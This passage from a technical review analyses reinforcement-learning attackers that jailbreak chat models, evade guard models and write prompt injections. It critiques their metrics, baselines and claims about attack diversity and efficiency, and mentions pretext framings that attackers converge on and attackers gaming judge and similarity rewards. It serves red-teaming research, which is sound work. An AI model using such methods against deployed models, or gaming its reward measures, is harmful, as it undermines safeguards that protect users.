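| LLaMA-3-Instruct | 0.724 | 10.47 | 7.58 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-Guard3-8B | 0.602 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 0.640 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.591 | 3.85 | 2.27 | 0.603 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.364 | 6.25 | 2.27 | 0.666 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.091 | 25.00 | 2.27 | 1.000 |

The attacker did very well against two older chat models and poorly against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. LLaMA-Guard, Granite-Guardian and ShieldGemma are guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. An attack on them presumably succeeds when they fail to flag something harmful, but Ikramullah and colleagues don't define success for these models, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for the chat models. The perfect diversity score for GPT-OSS-20B is probably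 due to how few successful prompts there were to compare.

### Where the query figures come from

Every row except LLaMA-3-Instruct fits 88 test items and exactly 200 calls to the target. For Qwen, 84 successes would give a success rate of 84/88 = 0.955 and 200/84 = 2.38 queries per success. For GPT-OSS-20B, eight successes would give 8/88 = 0.091 and 200/8 = 25. Multiplying both totals by the same whole number would also fit, such as 264 items and 600 calls over three training runs.

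This pattern is hard to reconcile with the stated procedure, which allows ten calls per item and stops when an attack succeeds. Under those rules, an attacker that succeeds 95% of the time should rarely use the same total number of calls as one that succeeds 9% of the time. Most likely, each test had a fixed total number of calls. In that case, queries per success equals 200 divided by the number of successes, so it contains the same information as the success rate and is not separate evidence that the attacker stops early or chooses its queries well.

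The success rates also come from different numbers of calls. The attacker made more than three times as many calls per item against LLaMA-3-Instruct as against the other targets, but still succeeded less often than against Qwen or Mistral. If there were only 88 items, the rates are imprecise. Eight successes in 88 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 17%, and Qwen and Mistral differ by a single item.

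These figures exclude the queries used in training, which Ikramullah and colleagues don't report. They do report 20,000 to 30,000 updates per run. If the attacker took one step per update, as is common with SAC, and most steps called the target, training used roughly 240 to 360 calls for each of the 83 successes on Mistral. Reusing the trained attacker can spread those calls over many later tests, but someone testing one model once would need all of them for that test.

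### Baselines that measure something else

Ikramullah and colleagues report a success rate up to 15% higher than earlier attacks and up to 65% fewer queries per success. They used published figures for the earlier attacks instead of running them themselves. Most of those figures came from tests on a different dataset, AdvBench, and they acknowledge that a controlled comparison is still needed.

More seriously, all five figures they list for Mistral-7B match numbers that Chen and colleagues published for Mixtral-8x7B, a different and much larger model. The numbers also measure the average similarity between the target's responses and the reference answers, not success rates. Chen and colleagues got very different results when they had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the question.

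| Attack | Success on Mistral-7B, as listed by Ikramullah and colleagues | Similarity on Mixtral-8x7B, from Chen and colleagues | Success on Mixtral-8x7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.569 |
| AutoDAN | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| PAIR | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.150 |
| GCG | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.119 |

The claimed 15% gain probably comes from comparing the SAC attacker's success rate of 0.943 with GPTFuzzer's similarity score of 0.786, which are different measures. GPT-4 judged RLbreaker successful on every test question against one model, compared with 94.3% for the SAC attacker. This doesn't show that RLbreaker is better, because the targets, questions and judges differ. RLbreaker's judged success rate was much lower against the other two models in the same table, at 52.5% for Llama-2-70b and 36.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

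The published table lists the same success rate, 0.724, for the SAC attacker and RLbreaker on LLaMA-3-Instruct, so it doesn't support the claim that SAC did best on all three chat models. Chen and colleagues didn't test any LLaMA-3 model, so RLbreaker's figure must come from another source.

The claim of 65% fewer queries compares 2.41 queries per success for SAC with 7.00 for RLbreaker. Chen and colleagues measured efficiency by running time, not by queries per success, so it is unclear where the 7.00 comes from. Even if that figure is correct, it comes from a different dataset and, judging by the success rate beside it, a different target.

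A test of SAC itself would change only the learning algorithm and keep the helper, judge, reward, dataset and query budget the same. Ikramullah and colleagues leave comparing SAC with PPO to future work. They also didn't test an attacker that picks operations at random, so we can't tell from their results how much the trained policy adds to what Yi-9B would achieve alone. In the closest controlled evidence, Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that double Q-learning, an off-policy method without an entropy term, performed about as well as PPO.

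The lack of a simple control matters because some requests succeed without any rewriting. Mohammedalamen and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Tiny-aya and counted 38.8% as successes. Their trained attackers reached 49.4% with a dense reward and 59.2% with a sparse one, so most of the apparent success against that model didn't depend on the attack.

### A reward that changes during training

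Ikramullah and colleagues rescale each rating using the lowest and highest values in the replay buffer:

rᵢ = (raw rating − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Suppose the raw success ratings have ranged from 2 to 6, so a rating of 5 is rescaled to 0.75. If later ratings widen the range to between 0 and 10, the same rating becomes 0.5. If the buffer keeps the earlier reward, the critic is trained to assign different values to identical results. The changing weights wᵢ(t) cause the same problem, because an early attempt may have received most of its reward for novelty, which has a lower weight later.

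Old attempts may also stay in the buffer throughout training, because it holds 500,000 steps, far more than the attacker would collect if it took one step for each of its 20,000 to 30,000 updates. A learner could avoid outdated rewards by storing the raw ratings and recalculating the reward each time it draws an attempt. Ikramullah and colleagues don't say whether theirs does this. Recalculation would make the stored rewards consistent with one another, but the critic would still have to follow a reward that keeps changing.

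Rescaling also affects what counts as a success, because the threshold of 0.5 applies to the rescaled rating. If a resistant target's responses have ranged from 0 to 3 out of 10, a response that scores 1.5 counts as a success. The same raw score would be a failure against a weaker target. If the final tests also use this threshold, the success rates of different targets are based on different standards.

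The judge that supplied the reward also decided which attacks succeeded in the final tests. If the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the tests would count those attacks as successes. The judge is also based on LLaMA-3-Instruct, one of the targets, so for that target a model evaluates responses from its own family. Ikramullah and colleagues leave checks against human ratings and other judges to future work. For some failures, a program can replace the judge. The attacker in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, detects leaked prompts by looking for eight-token sequences that match a collection of reference prompts.

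### An unspecified entropy setting

SAC has no standard default target entropy for mixed discrete and continuous actions, although Ikramullah and colleagues say they used one. The usual settings for discrete actions and for continuous actions lead to very different attackers.

With separate targets, the usual 98% rule for discrete actions would make the attacker choose its operations almost at random, and much of its success would come from the helper.

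If a single entropy target covers the whole action, perhaps −3 (−1 for each continuous setting), the attacker could always pick the same operation and get all its entropy from varying the length, temperature and persona. The published description therefore fits both an attacker that uses all five operations almost equally and one that uses only one of them.

Ikramullah and colleagues therefore do not clearly test their claim that SAC prevents collapse onto a few templates. They report neither how often the attacker used each operation nor the policy's entropy during training. The penalty for near-copies, the novelty rating and the helper's sampling could all produce varied wording without the entropy term. The role of the temperature setting is also unclear, because the policy is meant to choose the helper's sampling temperature but the evaluation settings give it a fixed default of 0.7.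 The paper also claims greater stealth, but its tables include no stealth scores.

### Training the strategy and the writer together

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, train the helper as well instead of keeping it fixed. At each turn of a conversation, a high-level policy chooses one of ten guides, which are short instructions such as adopting a particular persona or asking for clarification. A low-level policy then writes a message token by token. Both policies are based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The high-level policy adds a small network with ten outputs, and the low-level policy adjusts a limited set of extra weights.

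Both levels have critics but train with PPO, so the method is on-policy, unlike SAC. During training, the low-level policy often writes several candidate messages, and the high-level critic usually selects the one with the highest estimated value. This lets the attacker screen drafts before calling the target.

The high-level reward is the harmfulness of the target's response minus that of the attacker's own message:

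reward = R(response) − R(message).

The subtraction favours harmless-looking messages that draw harmful responses. Belaire and colleagues use Llama Guard to compute R, which they define as the probability of the label "safe". That definition is presumably a mistake in the text, because it would reward the attacker for safe responses.

The low-level policy receives the same reward plus a term for how closely the message follows the guide. To decide which tokens earned this total, G, the learner masks tokens in the finished message and calculates how much G falls. The reward for token i is the average fall over all masks that include it:

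r(i) = average of [G(message) − G(message without the masked tokens)].

Masking one token at a time can miss words that have the same effect. Suppose a message has a G of 0.8 and contains two words that each convey the harmful meaning. Removing either one leaves G at 0.8, but removing both lowers it to 0.2. With single-token masks, neither word gets credit. If the learner also masks the pair, each word gets the average of the two drops in G, 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3.

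A forty-token message has 40 single-token masks and 780 pairs. To save computation, Belaire and colleagues consider only the few tokens that receive the most attention in Llama Guard. Five tokens need 15 masks. In their tests, the full method did better than masking single tokens, dividing the reward evenly, or giving more of it to later tokens.

Masking requires no further queries to the target, because the learner masks a token in the message and rescores the recorded response. The result therefore measures how Llama Guard's scores depend on that token, not how the target would have replied without it. A word that was essential to getting the response could receive little credit if Llama Guard scores the response as equally harmful when the word is masked.

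The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, for which the attacker got at least one harmful response within thirty turns. The target could see the whole conversation. "Reworded guides" means that a language model improved the grammar of each guide before the attacker used it.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-8x22B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
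| Two levels, fixed guides | 97.0 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 43.5 |
| Two levels, reworded guides | 97.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 55.0 |
| Two levels, blank guides | 35.0 | 24.5 | 38.0 | 12.5 |
| Ferret | 82.5 | 81.7 | 50.5 | 18.7 |
| WildTeaming | 76.1 | 45.7 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
| PAIR | 52.5 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 12.5 |

Belaire and colleagues ran the earlier attacks in a common setting, which makes this a better comparison than one based on published figures. Their attacker wasn't best on every dataset, though. On WildBench requests, WildTeaming succeeded 77.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than either two-level attacker. The thirty-turn limit is also generous, and with five turns, success on HarmBench against that model was 62.5%. The reward came from the same kind of classifier that judged the responses, which may favour an attacker trained on its scores.

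Results may have fallen from 97.0% to 35.0% with blank guides partly because the writer no longer had a clear task. The guides contain the topic and the original harmful question as well as a strategy, and Belaire and colleagues say that only the high-level policy receives the goal directly. The fall therefore does not by itself show that choosing a strategy is very important. In a separate test, having more guides to choose from improved results only slightly, which suggests that having a guide matters more than choosing the right one. A test with randomly chosen guides would settle whether the choice matters.

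Belaire and colleagues also say the guides keep the attacker from collapsing onto a few messages. Their evidence is that the attacker succeeds less often without them. That doesn't establish collapse, because a low success rate can have many causes and an attacker that has collapsed can still succeed very often.

### Why a fixed helper suits replay

SAC could in principle choose among the ten guides, but training the writer at the same time would change how well each guide works, making old attempts in the replay buffer unreliable. Suppose a guide succeeded 20% of the time early in training and succeeds 60% of the time once the writer has improved. A critic trained on the earlier attempts would undervalue the guide.

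A frozen helper avoids this problem because each operation keeps the same distribution of results throughout training. Ikramullah and colleagues' attacker has this advantage, although its changing reward may cancel some of it. A frozen helper's limited range is therefore partly a trade-off for being able to reuse old attempts.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attacker that falls between these designs and is perhaps the most similar to the SAC attacker. At each turn of a conversation, a planner outputs a vector of continuous values that steers what an attacker language model writes, which allows finer adjustments than choosing from a list of options. The planner trains with TD3+BC, an off-policy actor-critic method. Like SAC, TD3 has two critics and delayed copies of them, but its policy is deterministic and it has no entropy term. The behaviour cloning (BC) term keeps the policy close to the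 actions in its training data, so it discourages the wide exploration that SAC's entropy term encourages.

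## Whether higher entropy yields more varied attacks

The argument that entropy makes red-teaming more varied has three steps: the entropy term keeps the attacker policy random, a random policy writes varied prompts, and varied prompts expose different weaknesses in the target. Each step can fail. The entropy term may be too weak to stop the policy from settling on one choice, or so strong that the policy stops writing sensible text. A random policy may vary only words that make no difference to the attack. And many differently worded prompts may all rely on the same trick and so expose the same weakness.

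### Entropy in the wording and in the strategy

Suppose that every prompt uses exactly one strategy. The entropy of the attacker's prompts then splits into two parts:

H(prompt) = H(strategy) + H(wording | strategy).

An entropy objective rewards the combined entropy of strategy and wording, so an attacker can get all of its entropy from wording. Varying the wording is also easier, because a paraphrase of a working attack will often work too, while a change of strategy may lower the success rate.

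The choice of strategy also makes up very little of a prompt's total entropy. A 100-token prompt with an average entropy of 1 nat per token has 100 nats, and an even choice among eight strategies accounts for only 2.1 of them. If the attacker dropped seven of the eight but kept its wording as varied as before, its average token entropy would fall from 1.00 to 0.98 nats, a change that someone watching a chart would probably not notice.

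Perfect training doesn't remove the problem. The best maximum-entropy policy gives each prompt a probability proportional to exp(r/α), so a strategy's share of attempts also depends on how many wordings it has. Suppose r is the success rate, and one strategy has ten wordings that each succeed 90% of the time, while another has a thousand that each succeed 80% of the time. At α = 0.1, the first strategy gets only 2.6% of the attempts.

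### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often measure variety among several attacks written for the same harmful request, so that differences in topic don't count. Four measures are common.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over next tokens | whether the varied tokens change the attack; random gibberish scores highest |
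| Self-BLEU | overlap in short word sequences between each attack and the others (lower means more varied) | one strategy in many wordings looks varied |
| Embedding distance | average distance between the vectors that a sentence encoder assigns to the attacks | the encoder also responds to topic and length, and an average can hide clusters of near-copies |
| Category coverage | how many kinds of attack from a fixed list appear, and how evenly | kinds missing from the list, and narrowing within one kind |

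Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and found that the embedding distance between attacks depended on their length even before training. The distance averaged 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of attack pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. An attacker that learns to write longer prompts can therefore appear to lose variety without changing its strategies.

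Word overlap can also err in the other direction, making attacks look more varied than they are. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the share of three-word sequences that two attacks for the same request did not have in common. This score began at 0.95 and stayed within a few per cent of it throughout training, while the attackers came to start between 62% and 92% of their prompts with the same four words. A four-word opening contains only two three-word sequences, so it barely affects the score.

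Category coverage also did not reflect a loss of variety in one run. The attacks became more evenly spread over the categories, but attacks of the same category and request became more similar, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

### A direct test of an entropy bonus

*Learning to Attack and Defend* introduces AdvGRPO, a method for training attackers with GRPO, and compares three ways of handling entropy. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-14B against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, then had each copy write eight attacks for every test request. The first copy had no entropy control beyond the usual KL penalty, and the second received an entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects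 cancel.

The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of a prompt, where the researchers expected the attacker to commit to a strategy, and only while average entropy was below 2 nats.

| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
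| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus kept the policy more random, and the prompts became somewhat more varied, but the sampled attacks showed no new basic strategy. Without the bonus, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With it, the attacker also used documentaries, training courses and consultants as pretexts. Every sampled attack still placed the request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting.

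The researchers regard this as one strategy presented in different ways, though someone else might count fiction and professional training as two. They based this judgement on reading samples rather than counting categories, so it is less firm than the figures in the table.

The bonus was also hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but at 0.15 it exploded and the prompts became incoherent. Switching the bonus off above 2 nats evidently didn't prevent this, possibly because switching it off doesn't push entropy back down. Lowering entropy depends largely on the reward, which incoherent prompts rarely earn.

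OPEFO avoided the entropy explosion and the loss of success, but it had little to correct because the updates that raised entropy nearly balanced those that lowered it already. Entropy started at 0.89 nats in the OPEFO run and ended at 1.02 nats for the attacker without entropy control. If both figures use the same measure, that attacker settled on a narrow set of framings without any lasting fall in token entropy. In another run without entropy control, however, entropy fell steadily.

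The reward design may have limited variety in all three attackers. Besides the reward for success, each attacker received a smaller reward for coherent prompts that stayed on the request and followed the strategy in its instructions. This gave it a reason not to look for other strategies. The researchers suggest training with several sets of instructions but did not try it.

### How a reward for success narrows an attacker

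Tava's experiments contain no entropy bonus, but they show in more detail what such a bonus would have to counteract. The first used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as a target that was also learning. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, with a very weak KL penalty. Tava defines diversity retention after update u as

retention(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0),

where d_b is the average embedding distance between attacks for request b, and update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 0.6 means that the attacks have kept 60% of their original spread.

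After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. Attacks had also become longer. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised retention to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so the increase in length probably explains part of the measured loss. Tava decided to stop after seeing late results that already showed a loss, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are.

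In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. The runs also ended with different mixes of strategies. In the last round of training, fictional or hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks in one run and 32% in another, although embedding distance had fallen by about the same amount in both.

The companion paper looks for the cause with three new runs. One repeats the original set-up, another freezes the target, and the last trains both models but halves the attacker's learning rate.

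| | Both models learn | Target frozen | Both learn, attacker at half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed to a smaller set of attacks sooner when the target was frozen than when it was learning. The narrowing therefore does not require a target that learns to block old attacks, leaving fewer that work. This matters for attack search, where the target is normally fixed.

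Tava traces the loss of variety to the reward. At all 72 updates in the three original runs, successful attacks resembled each other more than the attacks did as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was also about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. A reward that counts only success pushes the attacker towards this narrower group, and no term in the objective counteracts this.

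Group-relative training can make that push very uneven. If only one attack in a group of sixteen succeeds, its advantage (its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation) is 3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. An attacker could therefore learn to repeat a few early successes. But early luck can't fully explain the loss of variety, because variety was still falling late in training, and groups with a single success supplied only 2% to 8% of the positive advantage in the last three updates, down from 45% to 66% in the first three.

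The reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence for this rests on associations. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made successful attacks more probable. In the original runs, categories that were over-represented among successful attacks were hardly more likely to grow in the next round. Each new set-up had only one run, and two of them differed in retention by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings were still identical.

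The attacker largely abandoned alternatives that still worked. Late in the run where both models learned, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%, but the most common opening accounted for 83% to 88% of attacks. A policy that maximised only reward would eventually use the more successful group exclusively. At α = 0.1, the optimal maximum-entropy policy would still use the other openings in 27% of attempts, provided that both groups had equally many wordings. Entropy could therefore preserve such alternatives in principle.

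The half-rate run raises another doubt about the AdvGRPO comparison. After 12 updates, it had kept nearly all its variety, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded. When its success rate reached 40% to 50%, its average retention was 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the full-rate run at the same level of success. A run can therefore seem to preserve variety just because it has learned more slowly. AdvGRPO's attackers all trained for the same number of steps, and the one with the bonus was less successful, so some of its extra variety may be there only because it had learned less. A fairer comparison would stop the attacker without the bonus when its success rate reached 73% and measure its variety then.

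### Entropy when success is very rare

PISmith provides the best evidence for an entropy bonus. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist them, and removed parts of the method in turn. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over thirteen sets of tasks.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, with a KL penalty | 5% |
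| Extra weight on rare successes, no entropy bonus | 9% |
| Entropy bonus, no extra weight | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

In PISmith, adding an entropy bonus to the extra weighting raised success from 9% to 87%, whereas a similar bonus in AdvGRPO lowered it by ten percentage points. The results probably differ because of how often the attackers succeeded at the start. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt receives the same reward. PISmith samples fifteen attempts per group, so if 1% of attempts succeed, 86% of groups contain no success. If the policy becomes repetitive at that stage, it may never find an attack that works.

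AdvGRPO's attacker had an easier start, since it already succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23% of test requests before training. At that rate, only about 12% of groups of eight would contain no success, and a graded reward lets the attacker learn even from those. It didn't need extra randomness to find successful attacks, so the entropy bonus mostly pulled it away from those it had already found.

Training on more sets of tasks can also broaden such a search. When Yin and colleagues trained the complete method on examples from three sets of tasks instead of one, its average success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

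These experiments measure whether attacks succeed, not how varied they are. An attacker can search widely, find one reliable strategy and then use it everywhere. PISmith's design encourages this, because its entropy bonus weakens as successes become more common.

### Rewarding novelty

A more direct approach pays the attacker for prompts that differ from earlier ones. In the curiosity-driven red-teaming of Hong and colleagues (2024), the attacker earned a bonus for low similarity to its past prompts. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, reimplemented this and four other attackers on a common version of PPO. Their general objective is the judge's reward plus λ times a novelty reward. For the curiosity-driven attacker, they write the novelty of a prompt x as

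novelty(x) = −Σ φ(x)·φ(x′), summed over earlier prompts x′ drawn from a store,

where φ is a sentence embedding and the product measures similarity.

An entropy bonus depends on how evenly the policy currently spreads its choices, not on which attacks it has already tried. A policy that chooses evenly between two known attacks gets the same entropy bonus in its hundredth round as in its first, while its novelty reward falls as the store of past attacks fills with copies of those two.

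The attacker receives this novelty reward only after the last token. Another method in RedRFT rewards each token, using

1 / (ρ(s′) d(s′)),

where s′ is the text so far, ρ(s′) is its density among the stored attempts and d(s′) its density under the current attacker. The reward is high for partial texts that are rare in both. Zheng and colleagues found that the two kinds of novelty reward performed about equally well. A method that treats the trade-off between toxicity and variety as a constrained optimisation problem did better than the curiosity-driven one.

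When a novelty bonus is added to the reward, prompts that fail also receive it. If λ is too large, the attacker can get a high reward by writing unusual prompts that achieve nothing, as probably happened to the PPO attacker in Lee and colleagues' tests. The bonus is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because its value depends on how many prompts were in the store when it was calculated.

RedRFT therefore measures variety with a separate score based on the entropy of finished prompts. Each prompt scores −ln ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the estimated density of stored prompts around x, and the average score over all prompts estimates their entropy. Zheng and colleagues calculate the score after training, from the complete store, and do not count prompts that a separate detector marks as gibberish.

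The density estimate is the usual nearest-neighbour one, proportional to 1/Rⁿ, where R is the distance to the k-th nearest prompt and n is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The score is n ln R plus a constant, so a prompt with close neighbours scores low. This exposes repetition that an average distance can hide, because a repeated prompt's nearest neighbours are its own copies. But the score depends on the sentence encoder, which can place a new wording of an old strategy far from its neighbours.

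Attackers can exploit that weakness when similarity is part of the reward. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in RL-Hammer, an earlier GRPO attacker for prompt injection. When trained with rewards for low word overlap and for embedding distance, RL-Hammer earned them by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy.

### A dictionary of strategies

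PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies by first removing the wording. A language model reads each successful prompt injection and writes one or more short explanations of how it diverts the target from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An encoder turns these explanations into vectors, and sparse dictionary learning finds a smaller set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them:

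minimise over D and C: ½‖X − DC‖² + λ‖C‖₁.

X holds the explanations, D the basic strategies, and C the amount of each strategy in each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, while the second favours using few strategies for each explanation. An attack can combine two strategies, which a system with one label per attack would miss.

For a new attack, PIPETTE picks out the dictionary entries that best reconstruct its explanation. Another language model then rates how fully those entries account for the attack, and the rating becomes an explainability score between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is

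success × (1 − explainability score),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the dictionary already explains earns nothing extra, and one that it half explains earns 0.5. A failed attack earns nothing however new it is, which removes the incentive to write strange but useless prompts. PIPETTE periodically rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't profit by returning to a strategy that it used earlier.

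He and colleagues used the same score to examine RL-Hammer and PISmith. For successive points in training, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks each method had found so far, then tested how well it explained attacks from an unrelated method, ChatInject. The score should rise if an attacker keeps finding new strategies that other attacks also use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 when the target was Qwen3-4B and 0.35 when it was Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two points, despite its entropy bonus. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 and 0.77 for the same two targets.

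These results fit the view that token entropy and text distance don't ensure variety of strategy, but the score has weaknesses. PISmith's score drifts down as its collection of attacks grows. Adding attacks cannot remove strategies, so the drift must come at least partly from the measure. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the reconstruction. PIPETTE also has an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on a reward derived from this score, and the unseen attacks all came from one method. PIPETTE's attacker keeps PISmith's entropy bonus, so the experiment supports adding a strategy reward to the bonus, but not replacing the bonus.

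He and colleagues also tested whether finding more attacks helps repair a model. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33%. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on PISmith's attacks and another on RL-Hammer's. Under the most damaging of three new attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5% of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

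PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons, but there were only 40 test tasks, and in all but one comparison the two copies differed by only one or two tasks. The results show that a higher success rate in training doesn't guarantee a more useful set of attacks. They don't establish that lack of variety was the reason, because the two sets of attacks also differed in other ways.

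### What the results leave open for soft actor-critic

AdvGRPO, PISmith and PIPETTE all add an entropy bonus to the policy loss of an on-policy learner. Soft actor-critic differs in three ways that could matter. It can include entropy in the value function, it keeps learning from old attempts through replay, and it adjusts the entropy coefficient to reach a desired entropy, whereas the other methods adjust theirs according to the attacker's average reward. None of the experiments tests any of these three features.

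Setting a target entropy might make the bonus less fragile than AdvGRPO's, but it still controls only the entropy of the actions. If the actions are tokens, the attacker can reach the target by varying only its wording. Replay might help the attacker retain strategies it has stopped using, but it could also keep reinforcing a familiar strategy if most of the stored successes use it.

The argument for entropy is stronger when the actions are rewriting operations. If each operation is a distinct kind of attack, the entropy of the actions measures variety in strategy, and varying only the wording cannot raise it. Freezing the helper model also prevents it from learning to write increasingly similar prompts for one operation, which is one form of the narrowing that Tava observed within categories. This advantage is limited to the operations on the list.

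Combining soft actor-critic with a novelty reward would fill the replay buffer with outdated rewards, because a prompt that was new when the attacker stored it may later resemble hundreds of others. Recalculating its novelty would take computing time but no further queries.

One direct test would be to train Ikramullah and colleagues' attacker, which chooses from a short list of operations, with and without the entropy term, using the same number of queries. Researchers could then compare the operations each version uses and the strategies it finds at equal success rates.

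## How many target-model queries off-policy learning saves

The other argument for soft actor-critic is that an attacker should need fewer calls to the target if it reuses old attempts. Whether it does depends partly on which quantity one measures, because papers use "efficiency" to mean several different things.

### Four costs called efficiency

Training queries are the calls made to the target while the attacker learns. Queries per success are the calls the trained attacker makes for each successful attack. Gradient updates adjust the attacker's and critics' weights, which takes computing time but no queries. Wall-clock time is how long the whole run lasts.

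Off-policy learning is mainly used to reduce training queries, by making more gradient updates per query. This doesn't necessarily make training faster. If the target takes two seconds to respond, 20,000 queries take about eleven hours when sent one at a time, but about seven minutes when sent in parallel batches of 100. An on-policy attacker with large batches can therefore finish sooner even if it uses several times as many queries.

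Training queries matter most when the attacker will be used to find relatively few successful attacks. Suppose a trained attacker needs 2.4 queries per success after 20,000 training queries, while an untrained search needs 7. (Ikramullah and colleagues claim a similar gap, 2.41 against 7.00, but from mismatched tests.) Each success then takes 4.6 fewer queries, so training reduces the total number of queries only after about 4,350 successes (20,000/4.6).

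| Successes wanted | Trained attacker, including training | Untrained search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,240 queries | 700 queries |
| 1,000 | 22,400 | 7,000 |
| 4,350 | 30,440 | 30,450 |
| 20,000 | 68,000 | 140,000 |

Someone who wants a few hundred failures of one model would do better not to train. If an off-policy learner needed only 10,000 training queries, the break-even point would fall to about 2,170 successes, which is still a lot for a single test.

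Some training queries also succeed. If a tenth of the 20,000 do, the attacker already has 2,000 successes when training ends, and it breaks even at about 3,300 successes. But thousands of successes are useful only if they differ from one another. An attacker that keeps finding the same weakness may never make up for its training queries, however few queries each success takes.

### Failed attacks in the count

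Papers differ even on whether "queries per success" includes queries spent on failed attacks. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts only the queries spent on requests where the attack eventually succeeded. *There are Levels to It* similarly averages the number of conversation turns over successful attacks. Ikramullah and colleagues' figures appear to include queries spent on failed attacks.

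The difference can reverse a ranking. Yoon and colleagues allowed every method 50 queries per harmful request. In this table for the target GPT-OSS-20B, the last column adds the queries used on failed requests, assuming each used all 50.

| Method | Success rate | Queries per success, successful requests only | Queries per success, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 51.9% | 14.3 | 61 |
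| PAIR | 46.8% | 17.8 | 75 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.2% | 19.6 | 1,530 |
| TrailBlazer | 85.3% | 21.8 | 30 |
| RLbreaker | 4.5% | 26.0 | 1,090 |

On the published measure, TrailBlazer appears to need more queries than AutoDAN-Turbo, which almost never succeeds. When failed attacks are also counted, TrailBlazer needs the fewest queries of the five methods. Yoon and colleagues warn that a method can get a low figure by succeeding very rarely, and advise reading the figure together with the success rate.

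TrailBlazer uses the same five rewriting operations as RLbreaker and also learns with PPO. Its main change is to the state, which includes recent prompts, rewards, operations and features of the target's responses, weighted by their relevance to the current prompt. Against Llama-3.2-11B, this raised the success rate from 37% to 96% and lowered queries per success from 21.4 to 6.3. When queries spent on failed attacks are included, queries per success fell from about 106 to 9. A better record of the current attack can evidently save many queries without any replay.

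The size of that saving is uncertain, however. The attacker needed 17.9 queries per success with one past step in the state, 10.5 with three, 17.9 with four and 6.3 with five. Yoon and colleagues used five for this target and four for the others, apparently after seeing these results. They report training times of roughly five to seven hours but not the number of training queries, so readers can't calculate how many successes it takes for the queries saved to offset those used in training.

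### How replay saves queries

PPO uses each attempt in only a few updates. An off-policy attacker that updates once on 64 stored attempts after every query uses each attempt about 64 times on average. This reuse helps most when the network learns slowly, because a single update on a rare success may barely change the policy.

A Q-value critic can also save queries by combining information from different episodes. Suppose one episode turned prompt A into prompt B and then failed, and another passed through a prompt much like B and succeeded. The learning target for the step from A to B includes the estimated value of B, so the critic can learn that this step is promising even though no attack starting from A has worked. This saving disappears when every episode is a single attempt.

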